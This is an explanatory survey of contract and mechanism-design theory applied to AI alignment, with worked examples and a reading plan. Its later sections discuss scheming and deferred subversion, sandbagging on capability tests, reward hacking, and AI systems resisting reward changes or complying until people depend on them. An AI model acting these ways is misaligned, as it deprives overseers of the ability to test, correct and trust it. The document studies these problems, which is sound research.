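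A lemma in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the principal can protect against small errors at little cost by moving every payment slightly towards the full reward. If the principal replaces each payment t(x) with 0.9t(x) + 0.1x, the agent's pay rises by a tenth of the principal's old profit, x − t(x). The agent can then only switch to actions that were at least as profitable for the principal under the old payments, so the principal keeps at least 90% of its old profit. In the three-action example, the payments become 0, 0.1 and 3.4. The principal keeps 3.15 if the probability is 5/6, and 3.11 if it is 0.82.

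### Designing for the worst case

Max-min design means choosing the contract with the best worst case over the unknowns. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, applied it to a principal who knows some of the agent's actions but cannot assign probabilities to any others the agent may have. The principal judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could yield, whatever those other actions are. Carroll proved that, by this measure, no contract does better than the best linear one.

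The principal can guarantee itself a minimum average payoff because extra options never make the agent worse off. In Carroll's example, a contract pays the agent a third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would give the agent 400 on average. Whatever other actions are available, the agent will get at least 400 on average. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it gets at least 800 on average.

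More generally, suppose the agent gets a share α and has a known action with average reward R and cost c. The agent can then secure αR − c, which guarantees the principal at least

(1 − α)/α × (αR − c).

The best share is √(c/R), which guarantees the principal (√R − √c)². For careful work, R is 6 and c is 2, so the principal should offer about 58% and is guaranteed 1.07. Ordinary work gives a slightly lower guarantee of 1.

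The contract that pays 3 after a reward of 7, and nothing otherwise, illustrates why a non-linear contract cannot do better. The known actions give the agent 0.5. The worst unknown action costs nothing and produces a 7 just over a sixth of the time and a 0 otherwise. The agent would prefer it, and the principal would keep only about 0.67. The principal cannot end up with less because its profit is 0, 1 or 4 when the agent's pay is 0, 0 or 3. The profit is therefore always at least 4/3 of the pay, and the agent's expected pay is at least 0.5, so the principal expects at least 4/3 × 0.5 = 0.67.

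Raising the middle payment from 0 to 3/7 makes the contract linear, with a share of 3/7, so profit is exactly 4/3 of pay after every outcome. Since no payment has fallen, the known actions give the agent at least as much as before. They now give it 0.71, so the guarantee rises to 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95. Carroll shows that this step works for any contract. Sometimes it leaves a flat payment on top of the share, which the principal can remove without changing the agent's choice.

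*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof that should suit readers who followed the duality argument for hidden action. In the proof, an imaginary opponent adds one action to minimise the principal's profit, subject to the agent preferring that action. The opponent's problem is a linear program, and the 4/3 in the example is one of its dual variables.

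The theorem appeals to people who worry about unforeseen capabilities because the principal doesn't need to know everything the agent can do. The principal only needs to know of one action that is worth more than it costs, and the agent must respond to pay. UK AISI's problem list includes the question of what happens without the theorem's assumption that no action does severe harm. Carroll also says the model does not suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal privately from a bad action, such as by stealing the output.

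In the three-action example, if some unknown action could give the agent a private benefit of up to 1, the best share rises to 71% and the guarantee falls from 1.07 to 0.51. If the benefit could reach 4, which is the whole surplus from careful work, no contract guarantees the principal anything.

Carroll proves that offering the agent a menu of contracts, so that its choice might reveal what it can do, does not improve the principal's guarantee. A principal who already knew the agent's actions could always do better. At least by this measure, asking the agent about its hidden capabilities is therefore no substitute for the developer finding them independently.

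### Objections to the worst case

The table shows the principal's lowest possible profit from three contracts, depending on what it knows.

| Contract | Principal knows everything | Principal knows only costs and average rewards | Agent may have unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 after a reward of 7 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| Pay half the reward | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pay 58% of the reward | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

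Worst-case design may be too cautious, since the 58% share gives up almost 1 in profit to protect against a free action that may not exist. Carroll accepts that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce a lot at no cost, and adds a known minimum cost for each level of average output. The best contract is still linear. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) drops the worst-case assumption and shows that linear contracts are close to optimal when the principal has ordinary probabilities for what it does not know, provided it is uncertain enough. Paying a share can therefore make sense without worst-case assumptions, though the size of the share depends heavily on how pessimistic the principal is.

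More troublingly, the best contract depends on which unknowns the designer allows for, and it is different in each column of the table. The middle column illustrates a theorem from the 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues, in which the principal knows every action's cost and average reward but not how likely each reward is. A linear contract is again best, because its average payment depends only on the average reward.

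The best worst-case contract depends on what the principal doesn't know, and it isn't always linear. If the principal knows that reliable output takes the agent more effort than erratic output with the same average, Carroll's method can yield a payment that is quadratic in output. The theorem also fails if unknown actions can only be close to the known ones. Kambhampati and colleagues cite several other models in which the best worst-case contract is not linear.

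Carroll replies that the set of unknown actions does not have to be enormous. The theorem still holds if the agent has at most one extra action, as long as that action could be of any kind. A useful test for a safety argument is therefore whether the developer can rule out whole classes of behaviour. If so, the developer should use that knowledge and may find a better contract. Otherwise, the theorem gives the developer a good reason to pay the agent a share of the output.

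Kambhampati and colleagues also show that the principal can improve its guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, by offering a linear contract with a randomly drawn share. Randomizing can help because the action that is worst for the principal under one share may not be worst under another. It helps only if the agent's options do not depend on the draw.

### How much profit a fixed share can lose

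A principal who does know the probabilities may still prefer a linear contract for its simplicity. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen compared the profit from the best contract of any kind with the profit from the best linear one. With n actions, the first is at most n times the second, and in some examples the ratio comes arbitrarily close to n.

The upper bound has a short proof. As the share rises, the agent switches to actions that create more surplus (reward minus cost). At each switching point the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so the principal gets all of the added surplus and its profit is at least that large. The largest possible surplus is the sum of at most n such additions, so at least one switching point gives the principal at least 1/n of it, and no contract can give the principal more than the whole surplus.

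The examples that approach n make every linear contract equally poor. Here is one with three actions, each of which always produces the same reward:

| Action | Reward | Cost | Surplus | Share needed | Profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

A linear contract earns the principal at most 1. But the principal can infer the action from the reward, so it can pay 97.2 after a reward of 100, pay nothing otherwise and keep 2.8. In the general family, each reward is 1/ε times the one before, and action i has a surplus of i − ε(i − 1). As ε shrinks, the best contract's profit approaches n, the number of actions, while the best linear contract still earns 1.

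Rewards in this family grow exponentially, so having many actions requires a huge spread in rewards. The ratio therefore grows only with the logarithm of the spread between the highest and lowest average reward. The same holds for the spread in costs. Linear contracts can do very badly only when there are many actions and both spreads are large.

These bounds are more useful for identifying what causes losses than for predicting their size. If average rewards lie between 1 and 1,000, the theorem allows the best contract to earn up to 20 times as much as the best linear one. In the original three-action example, the best contract earns only 3.5, compared with 3 for the best linear one. Requiring payments to rise with the reward, but not linearly, hardly improves the worst case, where the ratio can still reach n − 1.

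### Learning a contract by trial and error

Suppose the principal knows none of the probabilities and has to learn them from experience. In each of S rounds it offers a contract, a new agent of unknown type responds, and the principal sees only the outcome. This is a bandit problem in which each contract is an arm. Regret is the total profit the principal loses compared with offering the best single contract every time.

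Zhu and colleagues found that linear contracts are much easier to learn than general ones. For linear contracts, the best achievable regret over S rounds grows as S^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For general contracts with m possible outcomes, no method can guarantee regret below the order of S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)), and their algorithm achieves about √m × S^(1 − 1/(2m + 1)). With ten outcomes, the lower bound is S^(11/12), which is nearly linear in S. Ignoring constants, reducing average regret per round to 0.1 would then take at least a trillion rounds, compared with about 1,000 for linear contracts.

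The reason is that the principal's profit jumps at certain shares and falls gradually after each jump. In the three-action example, a share below 1/4 earns the principal nothing. Profit jumps to 3 at a share of 1/4, falls to 2 just before 1/2, jumps back to 3 at 1/2 and then falls to zero. Raising the share from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore increases profit from 2.04 to 2.94. If the share is slightly too high, the principal loses only the extra pay, because a higher share never makes the agent switch to a less productive action.

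The principal can therefore test a grid of evenly spaced shares, one of which is sure to be just above the best share. A spacing of ε gives about 1/ε shares to test, and each takes about 1/ε² rounds to measure to within ε. Testing them all takes about 1/ε³ rounds, so after S rounds the average loss per round is about S^(−1/3) and the total loss is about S^(2/3).

A general contract sets m payments. Moving towards handing over the whole reward is still safe, but this guarantee holds only within a narrow cone of nearby contracts, and the number of cones needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with m. To show that no method can avoid this, Zhu and colleagues divide the space into tiny cubes, give the agent a different action in each, and make one action slightly less costly for the agent. The principal then has to search the cubes for the one with the best contract.

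That construction needs exponentially many actions, so learning may be much faster in less contrived settings. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that polynomially many samples are enough when all agents are identical and effort has diminishing returns. The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues also cites fast methods for a single type of agent with few actions.

### Learning from a sample of agents

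A principal can sometimes study a sample of agents before choosing a contract, as when a music platform tests royalty schemes on a few musicians. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, assumes that the principal can work out how much any contract would have earned from the sampled agents. The principal then picks the linear contract that would have earned the most. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough for this contract to earn within ε of the best linear one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

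The required sample size does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes. Choosing among all possible shares takes at most a constant factor more samples than estimating the profit from one fixed contract. An earlier bound that covered all linear contracts at once grew with the logarithm of the number of actions, which the principal may not know. The new bound matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor.

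The theorem's constants need improving. It requires about three million agents for an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, though Høgsgaard did not try to keep the constants small. The dependence on the error ε is better than in the bandit problem because each sampled agent provides information about every contract.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a class of functions can fit random noise. Profit jumps as the share changes, which would normally make it hard to bound. But each agent's average output never falls as the share rises, so a small set of representative linear contracts is enough to cover all of them.

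### An agent that misjudges the world

All these results assume that the agent knows the consequences of its own actions. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, drop that assumption for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The principal knows the true probabilities, while the agent plans with different ones. The incentive constraints therefore use the agent's beliefs, but the principal calculates its expected payment from the true probabilities.

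In the three-action example, the agent's overconfidence in careful work helps the principal at the agent's expense, and underconfidence hurts the principal. Suppose the agent thinks careful work produces a 7 with probability 11/12, when the truth is 5/6. A payment of 2.4 after a 7 is then enough to induce careful work. The agent expects to gain 0.2 but on average only covers its costs, and the principal keeps 4, the entire surplus. If the agent instead believes the probability is 3/4, careful work requires a payment of 4 and leaves the principal with 2.67, so the principal would settle for ordinary work and keep 3.

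In small simulations with five states, three actions and three steps, Yılmaz and colleagues found that mismatched beliefs raised the principal's profit on average. The principal promised more but paid less, because it could attach large payments to events that the agent thought were more likely than they were. This result is an average over random beliefs and may not hold for a particular agent.

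In practice, the principal also has to find out what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues gave the principal about 300 candidate models and let it update their probabilities after watching the agent act. With three steps per episode, the principal identified the right model. With one step, it sometimes failed because the agent rarely visited some states. When the right model was not among the candidates, the principal's estimates did not converge.

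Small errors about the agent's beliefs could cause large losses, and the statistical distance between the estimated and true beliefs predicted those losses poorly. A developer should therefore judge a model of an AI system's beliefs by both its fit and how well the resulting incentives work. The study has two large gaps. The principal sees every action, which removes the hidden-action problem, and the study offers no theoretical guarantees.

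### What to read, and where to contribute

The nearest textbook treatments are section 9.6 of Laffont and Martimort's draft and chapter 10 of Börgers, though both are only background. Börgers's chapter belongs to the literature that Bergemann and Morris survey, which shows a similar fragility in mechanism design. In some standard models, a designer who knows exactly how agents' beliefs relate to their valuations can take the agents' entire surplus. According to the survey, Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that this result fails when that relationship is less simple.

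Readers do better to go straight to the articles. The first ten pages of Carroll's article contain the model, theorem and proof, and the next three cover replies to the main objections. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives a shorter account for computer scientists. For approximation, sections 3 and 5 of *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* are clear and almost self-contained. The 2024 monograph by Dütting and colleagues covers linear contracts in chapter 4 and learning in chapter 7.

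Robust and learned contracts are probably the easiest part of contract theory for a machine learning researcher to contribute to. The proofs use bandit algorithms, covering arguments and linear programming duality, and a machine learning researcher can learn the basic contract model faster than an economist can learn these tools. The experiments are also small enough to run on a laptop.

Several questions remain open. Dütting and colleagues ask in their 2026 introduction whether general contracts become easy to learn when better results are always stronger evidence of effort. Høgsgaard's result covers only linear contracts, so the exact sample size needed for richer classes is still unknown. Yılmaz and colleagues want to extend their method to hidden actions and to a continuous range of possible beliefs. This last project is the closest to alignment, since a developer can rarely be sure what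 a model believes and often cannot see everything it does.

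## How far the results carry over to trained AI systems

LaCroix notes that researchers now often describe alignment as a principal–agent problem. The agents in the textbooks, however, already have their own preferences and work for pay. A result is less useful to alignment researchers the more it depends on these assumptions.

### The dispute over agency failures

The best-known argument about whether these results carry over to trained AI systems began with a scenario by Paul Christiano. In it, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, at the expense of what people want. Systems that seek influence gradually spread until people can no longer regain control.

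The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing in the economics of agency supports a failure on that scale. He expects both the benefits and the losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. In his example, a twelve-year-old monarch would probably do better with more capable ministers. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents in them are still modest, so anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

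Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents whom someone can punish, so Hanson's conclusion assumes that institutions or rivals could punish AI systems too. One commenter objected that the relevant evidence is whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. The objection is fair, but Armstrong's argument about punishment doesn't depend on the examples.

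Another comment on Armstrong's post notes that a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents get smarter. Hanson's own list of what makes agency harder is also less reassuring than it looks. It includes agents who coordinate easily, which copies of one model might do. (It also includes agents who are hard to replace, and copying helps there.)

Carlier and Davidson (2020) gave the fullest reply. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They argued that the models are brittle, since small changes in the assumptions can produce quite different contracts. They also objected that rents measure only what an agent gains from its task, not what it does with those gains. Christiano told them that the scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems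 accumulate and later use against people.

Unknown actions are probably the most serious problem. In nearly all the models, the principal knows everything the agent could do and can decline to hire it, so delegation never leaves the principal worse off on average. Suppose the agent in the three-action example has a fourth action, which costs it 1, always brings a reward of 7 and later causes damage of 100. A principal unaware of this action pays 3 when the reward is 7. The agent chooses the harmful action because it gains 2 from it and only 0.5 from careful work. The principal ends up with −96, a loss that the agent's rent of 2 does not indicate. A principal who knew about the action could pay 1 after either positive reward, get ordinary work and keep 3. The losses in the literature are therefore modest partly because the models assume that the principal knows all the agent's possible actions.

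Carlier and Davidson doubted that anyone would learn much from a model with an unaware principal, because the disaster follows directly from the assumption that the principal is unaware. Commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the supply and demand model is useful even though its conclusions follow just as directly from its assumptions. Another thought the framework was worth extending even where existing results don't apply, for example by making the agent more powerful than the principal and measuring more than rent.

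Economists have begun to do this. Carroll's theorem already allowed for unknown actions, though not catastrophic ones. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI agent whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown to the designer.

### Pay, consent and enforcement

Training rewards cost the developer nothing, unlike a landlord's payments. As Agarwal and colleagues say of their solver and auditor, the principal cares about the behaviour that rewards produce, not the rewards themselves. Much of the textbooks' subject matter therefore does not apply. In the three-action example, a developer could get careful work at no cost by setting a score of 30 after a 7.

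Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited. Under that assumption, if several agents hold sufficiently distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can induce any outcome they can carry out. The designer uses a proper scoring rule to reward each agent's report about the others, then adds rewards that cancel the agent's own preferences. Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a benchmark. In practice, rewards need a cap to limit reward hacking, as in the model by Wang and colleagues.

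Payment may matter again after deployment. Carlier and Davidson suggest treating computing power as the wage, so that rent becomes the computation the agent can divert to its own purposes. This works only if the agent wants computing power.

A model cannot decline to be trained, so training has no participation constraint and lacks the usual baseline for measuring rent. But something similar to the constraint could return with more capable systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a developer may need to "buy out" a system that can resist changes to its reward, by making the new reward attractive under the old one. The first reward function would then affect how much the developer has to offer the system for every later correction, and the system would have a reason to increase that amount.

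Enforcement is easy during training because software applies the reward automatically. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's essay therefore saw the reward as a contract with perfect enforcement. After deployment, the developer must rely on its power to restrict, retrain or shut down the system. Carlier and Davidson argue that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them, but this offers little protection against a system that complies until people depend on it.

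### Preferences that the developer helps to shape

The largest difference is that economists take the agent's preferences as given, whereas an AI developer can change both a system's incentives and its preferences. A contract, for example, changes what a tenant farmer earns from ploughing, but not how much he likes ploughing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the relationship between designer and system ought to be cooperative, since the designer sets the system's goal. Conflict arises once the system is trained on a reward that differs from what people value. They call a system weakly strategic if it merely scores well on its own reward at people's expense. A strongly strategic system might also manipulate people or rewrite its reward function. They apply the theory of ownership and the multi-task problem to weakly strategic systems, which already exist. For strongly strategic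 systems, they use control rights, signalling and renegotiation.

A developer's control over preferences is also incomplete. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, traces an AI agent's goals to its training data, the examples and rewards used to train it, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. Some of these change with every task, whereas the agent in an economist's model has the same type throughout a contract.

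A reward can therefore shape a model's habits and preferences, or it can act as an incentive, where the model anticipates the reward and tries to get it. Contract theory describes only the second case. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its code passes the tests. If the reward acts as an incentive, the model should stop trying to pass them once the reward ends, as a worker would when a bonus scheme closes. If the reward has shaped the model's preferences, the model will keep trying to pass tests after deployment, perhaps by writing code that passes them but does nothing else. Better monitoring can deter a model that is seeking a reward, but a model with the wrong preferences needs different training.

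The textbook solution of selling the project to the agent also changes when the agent is an AI system. In the three-action example, the principal charged 4 up front and handed over the whole reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat giving an AI system the true human utility function as the equivalent. They suggest that a company might reward a photo-tagging system for the size of the social network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. The system needs no money to buy the firm, but its developer has to measure everything of value and put it into the reward, whereas a human owner automatically receives whatever the firm earns.

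Bergemann and colleagues keep preferences fixed within their model but assume the designer doesn't know them. In their standard setting, the designer wants the action to equal θ, a number that describes the situation. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one it prefers. If the designer knows that b is 2, a reward that falls by 4 for each unit increase in the action makes the agent choose exactly θ. If b is actually 3, the same reward leaves the action 1 too high. If giving rewards doesn't reduce the designer's payoff, its only loss comes from uncertainty about the bias, which is a good argument for interpretability research.

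All this assumes that models behave rationally. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) think the assumption suits language models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. That does not follow, since such training can produce a model that does not consistently optimise anything. Bergemann and colleagues make a weaker assumption, because they allow "AI preferences" to be shorthand for coherent behaviour. They add that selection can produce strategic-looking behaviour without any planning, if retraining removes only the misconduct that developers detect. Early evidence, from models now long out of date, was mixed. A comment on Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a shopping task, but GPT-4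 adjusted less when the researchers changed who knew what.

### A model that responds gradually to rewards

A textbook agent switches entirely to whichever action pays best. A trained model shifts by degrees, and the February 2026 paper on reward shaping by Wang and colleagues builds this into the contract problem. If β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the model's initial behaviour, the trained model gives answer y a probability proportional to

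initial probability of y × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the score. The penalty is a relative entropy, so economists would call this an entropy-regularised best response. The developer moves first and chooses scores between 0 and a cap, knowing that the model will respond in this way. Games with a leader and a follower are called Stackelberg games.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under the best scores, answers above a threshold get the full cap and answers below it get zero. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with. In the earlier example with a left-leaning and a neutral reply, scores of 0 and 3 gave the user an average value of 1.69, so the threshold is also 1.69.

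The cap determines how selective the developer should be. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, the model initially gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and β is 1. With a cap of 3, the developer should reward only the best answer, for an average value of 1.48. With a cap of 1.6, it should also reward the middle answer, for an average of 0.96, because the weaker reward can't make the rare best answer common enough to rely on alone.

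They tested a smoothed version on two models with 8 billion parameters, using the scores to steer word choice as the model wrote. The smoothed version had the highest average reward in every setting, although some gains were small, such as from 3.23 to 3.33. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers at least as good as those from unshaped rewards about 67% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two identical methods that tied a third of the time would also score 67%.

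The theorem is neat, and anyone who tunes reward models could use it. But the developer in this model knows what the user values and sees every answer. Nothing is hidden, so by Laffont and Martimort's definition this isn't an incentive problem. The paper corrects how the agent responds but leaves out the information problem that contract theory is meant to solve.

### Whether behaviour moves with the contract

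In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) asks the more basic question of whether an AI agent responds to a contract at all. Su argues that an incentive can change an optimising agent's behaviour only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. A researcher can therefore vary one term of the contract, hold the rest fixed and measure the response.

Su's November 2026 experiment used 60 tasks that a program could check, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Each task ran once under every combination of two prompts and two levels of resources, for 240 runs. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. At the lower resource level, the agent had a small model and one attempt. At the higher level, it had a stronger model with more room to reason for the more valuable tasks, and a second attempt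 at any task it failed.

| Prompt | Resources | Tasks solved | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90% | 6.64 |
| Persuasive | Fixed | 87% | 5.84 |
| Neutral | Extra | 100% | 1.62 |
| Persuasive | Extra | 100% | 1.52 |

The persuasive prompt made no detectable difference (p = 0.62). Under the neutral prompt, the extra resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% (p = 0.032), at 4.8 times the overall cost. Su's abstract gives p = 0.008 for this improvement, but that is the value for the persuasive prompt.

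The improvement does not show that the agent responded to an incentive, because a stronger model with a second attempt would solve more tasks even if it ignored its contract. The comparison of prompts is a fairer test, but the fixed agent already solved every task outside scheduling, so only 15 tasks could show any improvement. Su also concedes that "we cannot pay a language model". A better experiment would keep the model and the number of attempts fixed, make a real benefit depend on earlier results, and test whether behaviour changed.

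Su's simulations show much larger gains, with the return on resources rising from 7.09 to 16.67. But Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, so the simulations test whether the theory is consistent and can't show how real models behave.

Su also argues that a lasting relationship can replace part of a bonus, because the agent has future work to lose. The idea is standard, but Su's formula understates how much the agent must value that future work. In the earlier project, work costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, so a single job needs a bonus of 2.5. If the bonus is only 2 and the principal ends the relationship after any failure, Su's formula implies that the agent works if it values the next job at least 25% as much as the current one. The correct threshold is 50%, because the agent still has a 20% chance of failing when it works, which the formula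 ignores.

### Scheming in the language of contracts

In a January 2026 position paper that reports no experiments, Rauba and colleagues argue that the framework fits any system in which one model delegates to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything its sub-agents have read, can't interpret their parameters and often doesn't see their reasoning. There is also evidence that models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them. These conditions supply the hidden information and conflicting aims that an incentive problem requires.

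Rauba and colleagues then apply the framework to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. They classify scheming as hidden action if a deployed model is already working against its principal, and as hidden information about the model's type if it behaves well in testing so that it can act freely later. They consider the safety literature's terms for these cases, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", unnecessary. They admit that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest treating public release as the moment of signing.

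This translation helps a newcomer choose which chapters to read, but it blurs an important case. A model that hides its type to misbehave later involves both hidden information and hidden action, which economists treat in mixed models such as those in Laffont and Martimort's chapter 7. Rauba and colleagues list audits, reputation and tournaments as possible remedies but don't design any, and they don't explain what a principal could offer a model as a reward. Their one worked contract pays 100, although a bonus of 30 would be enough for a risk-neutral agent, since effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of finding gold from 1/3 to 2/3.

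Bergemann and colleagues handle the mixed case, in which an agent reports its type and then acts. The report can be a test score or a record from a trial deployment. A good mechanism must deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from doing both. A capable model can imitate a weak one by failing a test on purpose, but a weak model cannot imitate a capable one by passing a test that is beyond it.

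They apply this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, when the designer decides how much freedom to give each model:

- **More capable models are less biased.** The designer wants to give capable models more freedom, so they have a reason to show what they can do. Weak models can't copy them. The designer does as well as if it knew every model's type.
- **More capable models are more biased.** The designer would like to restrict capable models more, so they pretend to be weak. The designer can do no better than give every model the same permissions, and testing achieves nothing.

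This is the most useful result in the recent papers because it turns a general worry about sandbagging into an empirical question about how capability and bias are related. It holds only if the two vary together along a single scale.

### Which textbook results survive

Results about what evidence can reveal generally carry over to training. Results that come from the expense of paying an agent mostly do not.

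| Textbook result | In training | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No payment can induce an action that a cheaper mixture imitates | Survives | Higher rewards raise the return to honest work and to the imitation equally |
| Informative signals improve a contract | Survives in part | They can expose imitation, but there is no pay for risk to save |
| Rewards for measured tasks draw effort from unmeasured ones | Survives in part | The loss depends on how far rewarded habits spread, as in the reward-hacking model |
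| Revelation principle | Survives in adapted form | The mechanism must also secure obedience, and the developer must keep its word |
| Limited liability gives the agent costly rent | Fails | Scores cost nothing |
| The principal orders too little from high-cost agents | Fails if rewards are free | The principal has no rent to save |
| Incentives conflict with insurance | Mostly fails | A system trained on average reward needs no compensation for risk |

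The last three results apply again when a customer pays a company for an AI service, because the company wants money and may dislike risk. The screening result also applies when the reward is something scarce, such as computing power.

Carroll's argument for linear contracts becomes stronger in one respect when the developer gives up nothing by rewarding the agent. A principal who knew only about careful work could guarantee itself just 1.07 of the average reward of 6, because it had to pay the agent part of the reward. A developer with free rewards can set the score at ten times the true reward. Careful work then gives the agent 10 × 6 − 2 = 58, so it will never choose an action with an average reward below 5.8, provided it responds to the score and no action benefits it privately. But the score must include everything the developer values. If it leaves out the damage of 100 in the earlier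 example, the agent may still choose the harmful action, however large the multiple.

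## An order of study for a machine learning researcher

The results that apply best to AI training concern evidence, unmeasured work and truthful reports. A machine learning researcher can learn the basic versions in about 30 hours and could be ready to write a first paper after about 120. University courses usually take longer, partly because they also cover topics like auctions and bargaining over trade.

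### How university courses order the material

Course 14.129, archived on MIT OpenCourseWare, follows Bolton and Dewatripont almost from start to finish. It begins with one principal and one agent (chapters 2 to 4 and 6), then covers several agents (7 and 8), repeated contracts (9 and 10) and incomplete contracts (11 to 13). The lecturers add mechanism design, implementation theory and collusion, and leave out finance, bargaining and the theory of organisations. This order suits students who finish the course, but those who stop halfway miss incomplete contracts, which alignment papers use often.

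In Martimort and Rey's course in Toulouse, Rey teaches hidden information and then hidden action. Martimort follows with mechanism design, from the revelation principle through public goods, trade and auctions to hierarchies. The course has 36 hours of lectures and 15 hours of tutorials, and students must already know microeconomics and game theory.

The part on hierarchies is worth reading for anyone who works on AI monitors because it covers loss of control in long chains of command and collusion within them. Its list of articles is probably the closest substitute for Laffont and Martimort's unpublished second volume.

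The University of Bonn's course *Mechanism Design and Social Choice* (2021) covers hidden information, hidden action and incomplete contracts, and recommends only a basic microeconomics module beforehand. It aims to teach students to understand and criticise current research, which is close to working fluency. The university allots 60 hours to lectures and 165 to self-study.

The University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Microeconomics III* is a much shorter course, at 20 hours. It uses chapter 23 of Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, chapters 2 and 3 of Börgers, and chapters 2 and 4 of Laffont and Martimort. It starts with mechanisms for several agents and ends with hidden action.

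All these courses require some knowledge of economics but little programming. A machine learning researcher usually has the opposite background, so it makes sense to start with hidden action, which needs optimisation but no knowledge of equilibrium.

### A reading group without a textbook

The Mechanism Design for AI Safety reading group began in September 2022 and read papers for twelve weeks, with no economics textbook. The first week covered Hadfield-Menell's work on alignment as a principal–agent problem, the second covered how trained models can acquire goals of their own, and the third covered scoring rules for decisions. Later weeks covered corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), hidden communication between AI agents, and decision theory. Only about three of the twelve weeks were spent on papers an economist would call mechanism design.

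The organisers expected the typical member to be a doctoral student in economic theory who had already taken an introductory course on AI safety and so needed no textbook. The list mainly showed economists where their tools might apply, and a machine learning researcher who followed it would learn little economics. The organiser also found that the order hardly mattered after the second week, but this is true only for readers who already have that background.

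After finishing its reading list, the group moved to monthly meetings. *Mechanism Design for AI Safety* (Hudson, 2023) announced a three-day retreat in Miami that March, where about ten people would draft a research agenda. Most of the group's members were doctoral students or postdocs. The group later became a seminar series called Principled Agents.

Alignment study guides cover the subject only briefly. John Wentworth's long guide for theoretical researchers recommends an introductory microeconomics course, Stephen Boyd's lectures on convex optimisation, and *Games and Information* by Eric Rasmusen, a textbook that covers principal–agent problems, signalling and mechanism design. Wentworth considers the textbook's choice of topics exactly right but does not love the writing. His guide includes none of the four standard graduate texts. He favours breadth, arguing that a researcher needs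 to know a tool well enough to recognise where it might apply. A researcher with that level of knowledge could notice a principal–agent problem but would need further study to solve it.

### A route of about 30 hours, for reading papers

The hours below are estimates based on page counts and include time for the exercises. They are for a reader who is comfortable with probability and constrained optimisation.

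| Step | Reading | Exercise | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The finite model | Dütting and colleagues, the whole 2026 introduction | Solve the three-action example by hand, then in code | 5 |
| 2. Hidden action | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 4.2 to 4.7 | Find how costly careful work must become before the principal settles for ordinary work | 6 |
| 3. Hidden information | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 2.2 to 2.7 and 2.10 | Derive the two-type contract without the book | 5 |
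| 4. Unmeasured work | Holmstrom and Milgrom, introduction and section 2 | Show that any bonus for test scores drives out all other teaching | 3 |
| 5. Several agents | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007 background | Find a pair of lies that defeats the VCG rule | 3 |
| 6. Unknown actions | Carroll, first ten pages | Derive the best share, √(c/R) | 3 |
| 7. Application | One alignment paper from 2026 | Change its main assumption and solve it again | 5 |

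The time allotted to steps 2 and 3 works out to three or four pages an hour, which may seem slow to someone used to machine learning papers. The pages have few words and many inequalities, and most of the time should go into reproducing the inequalities. For comparison with the last step, the reading group asked its members to set aside five to seven hours for each week's reading.

Steps 4 to 6 can come in any order. Someone with only a weekend can stop after step 3, since most alignment papers that borrow from contract theory use either hidden action or hidden information.

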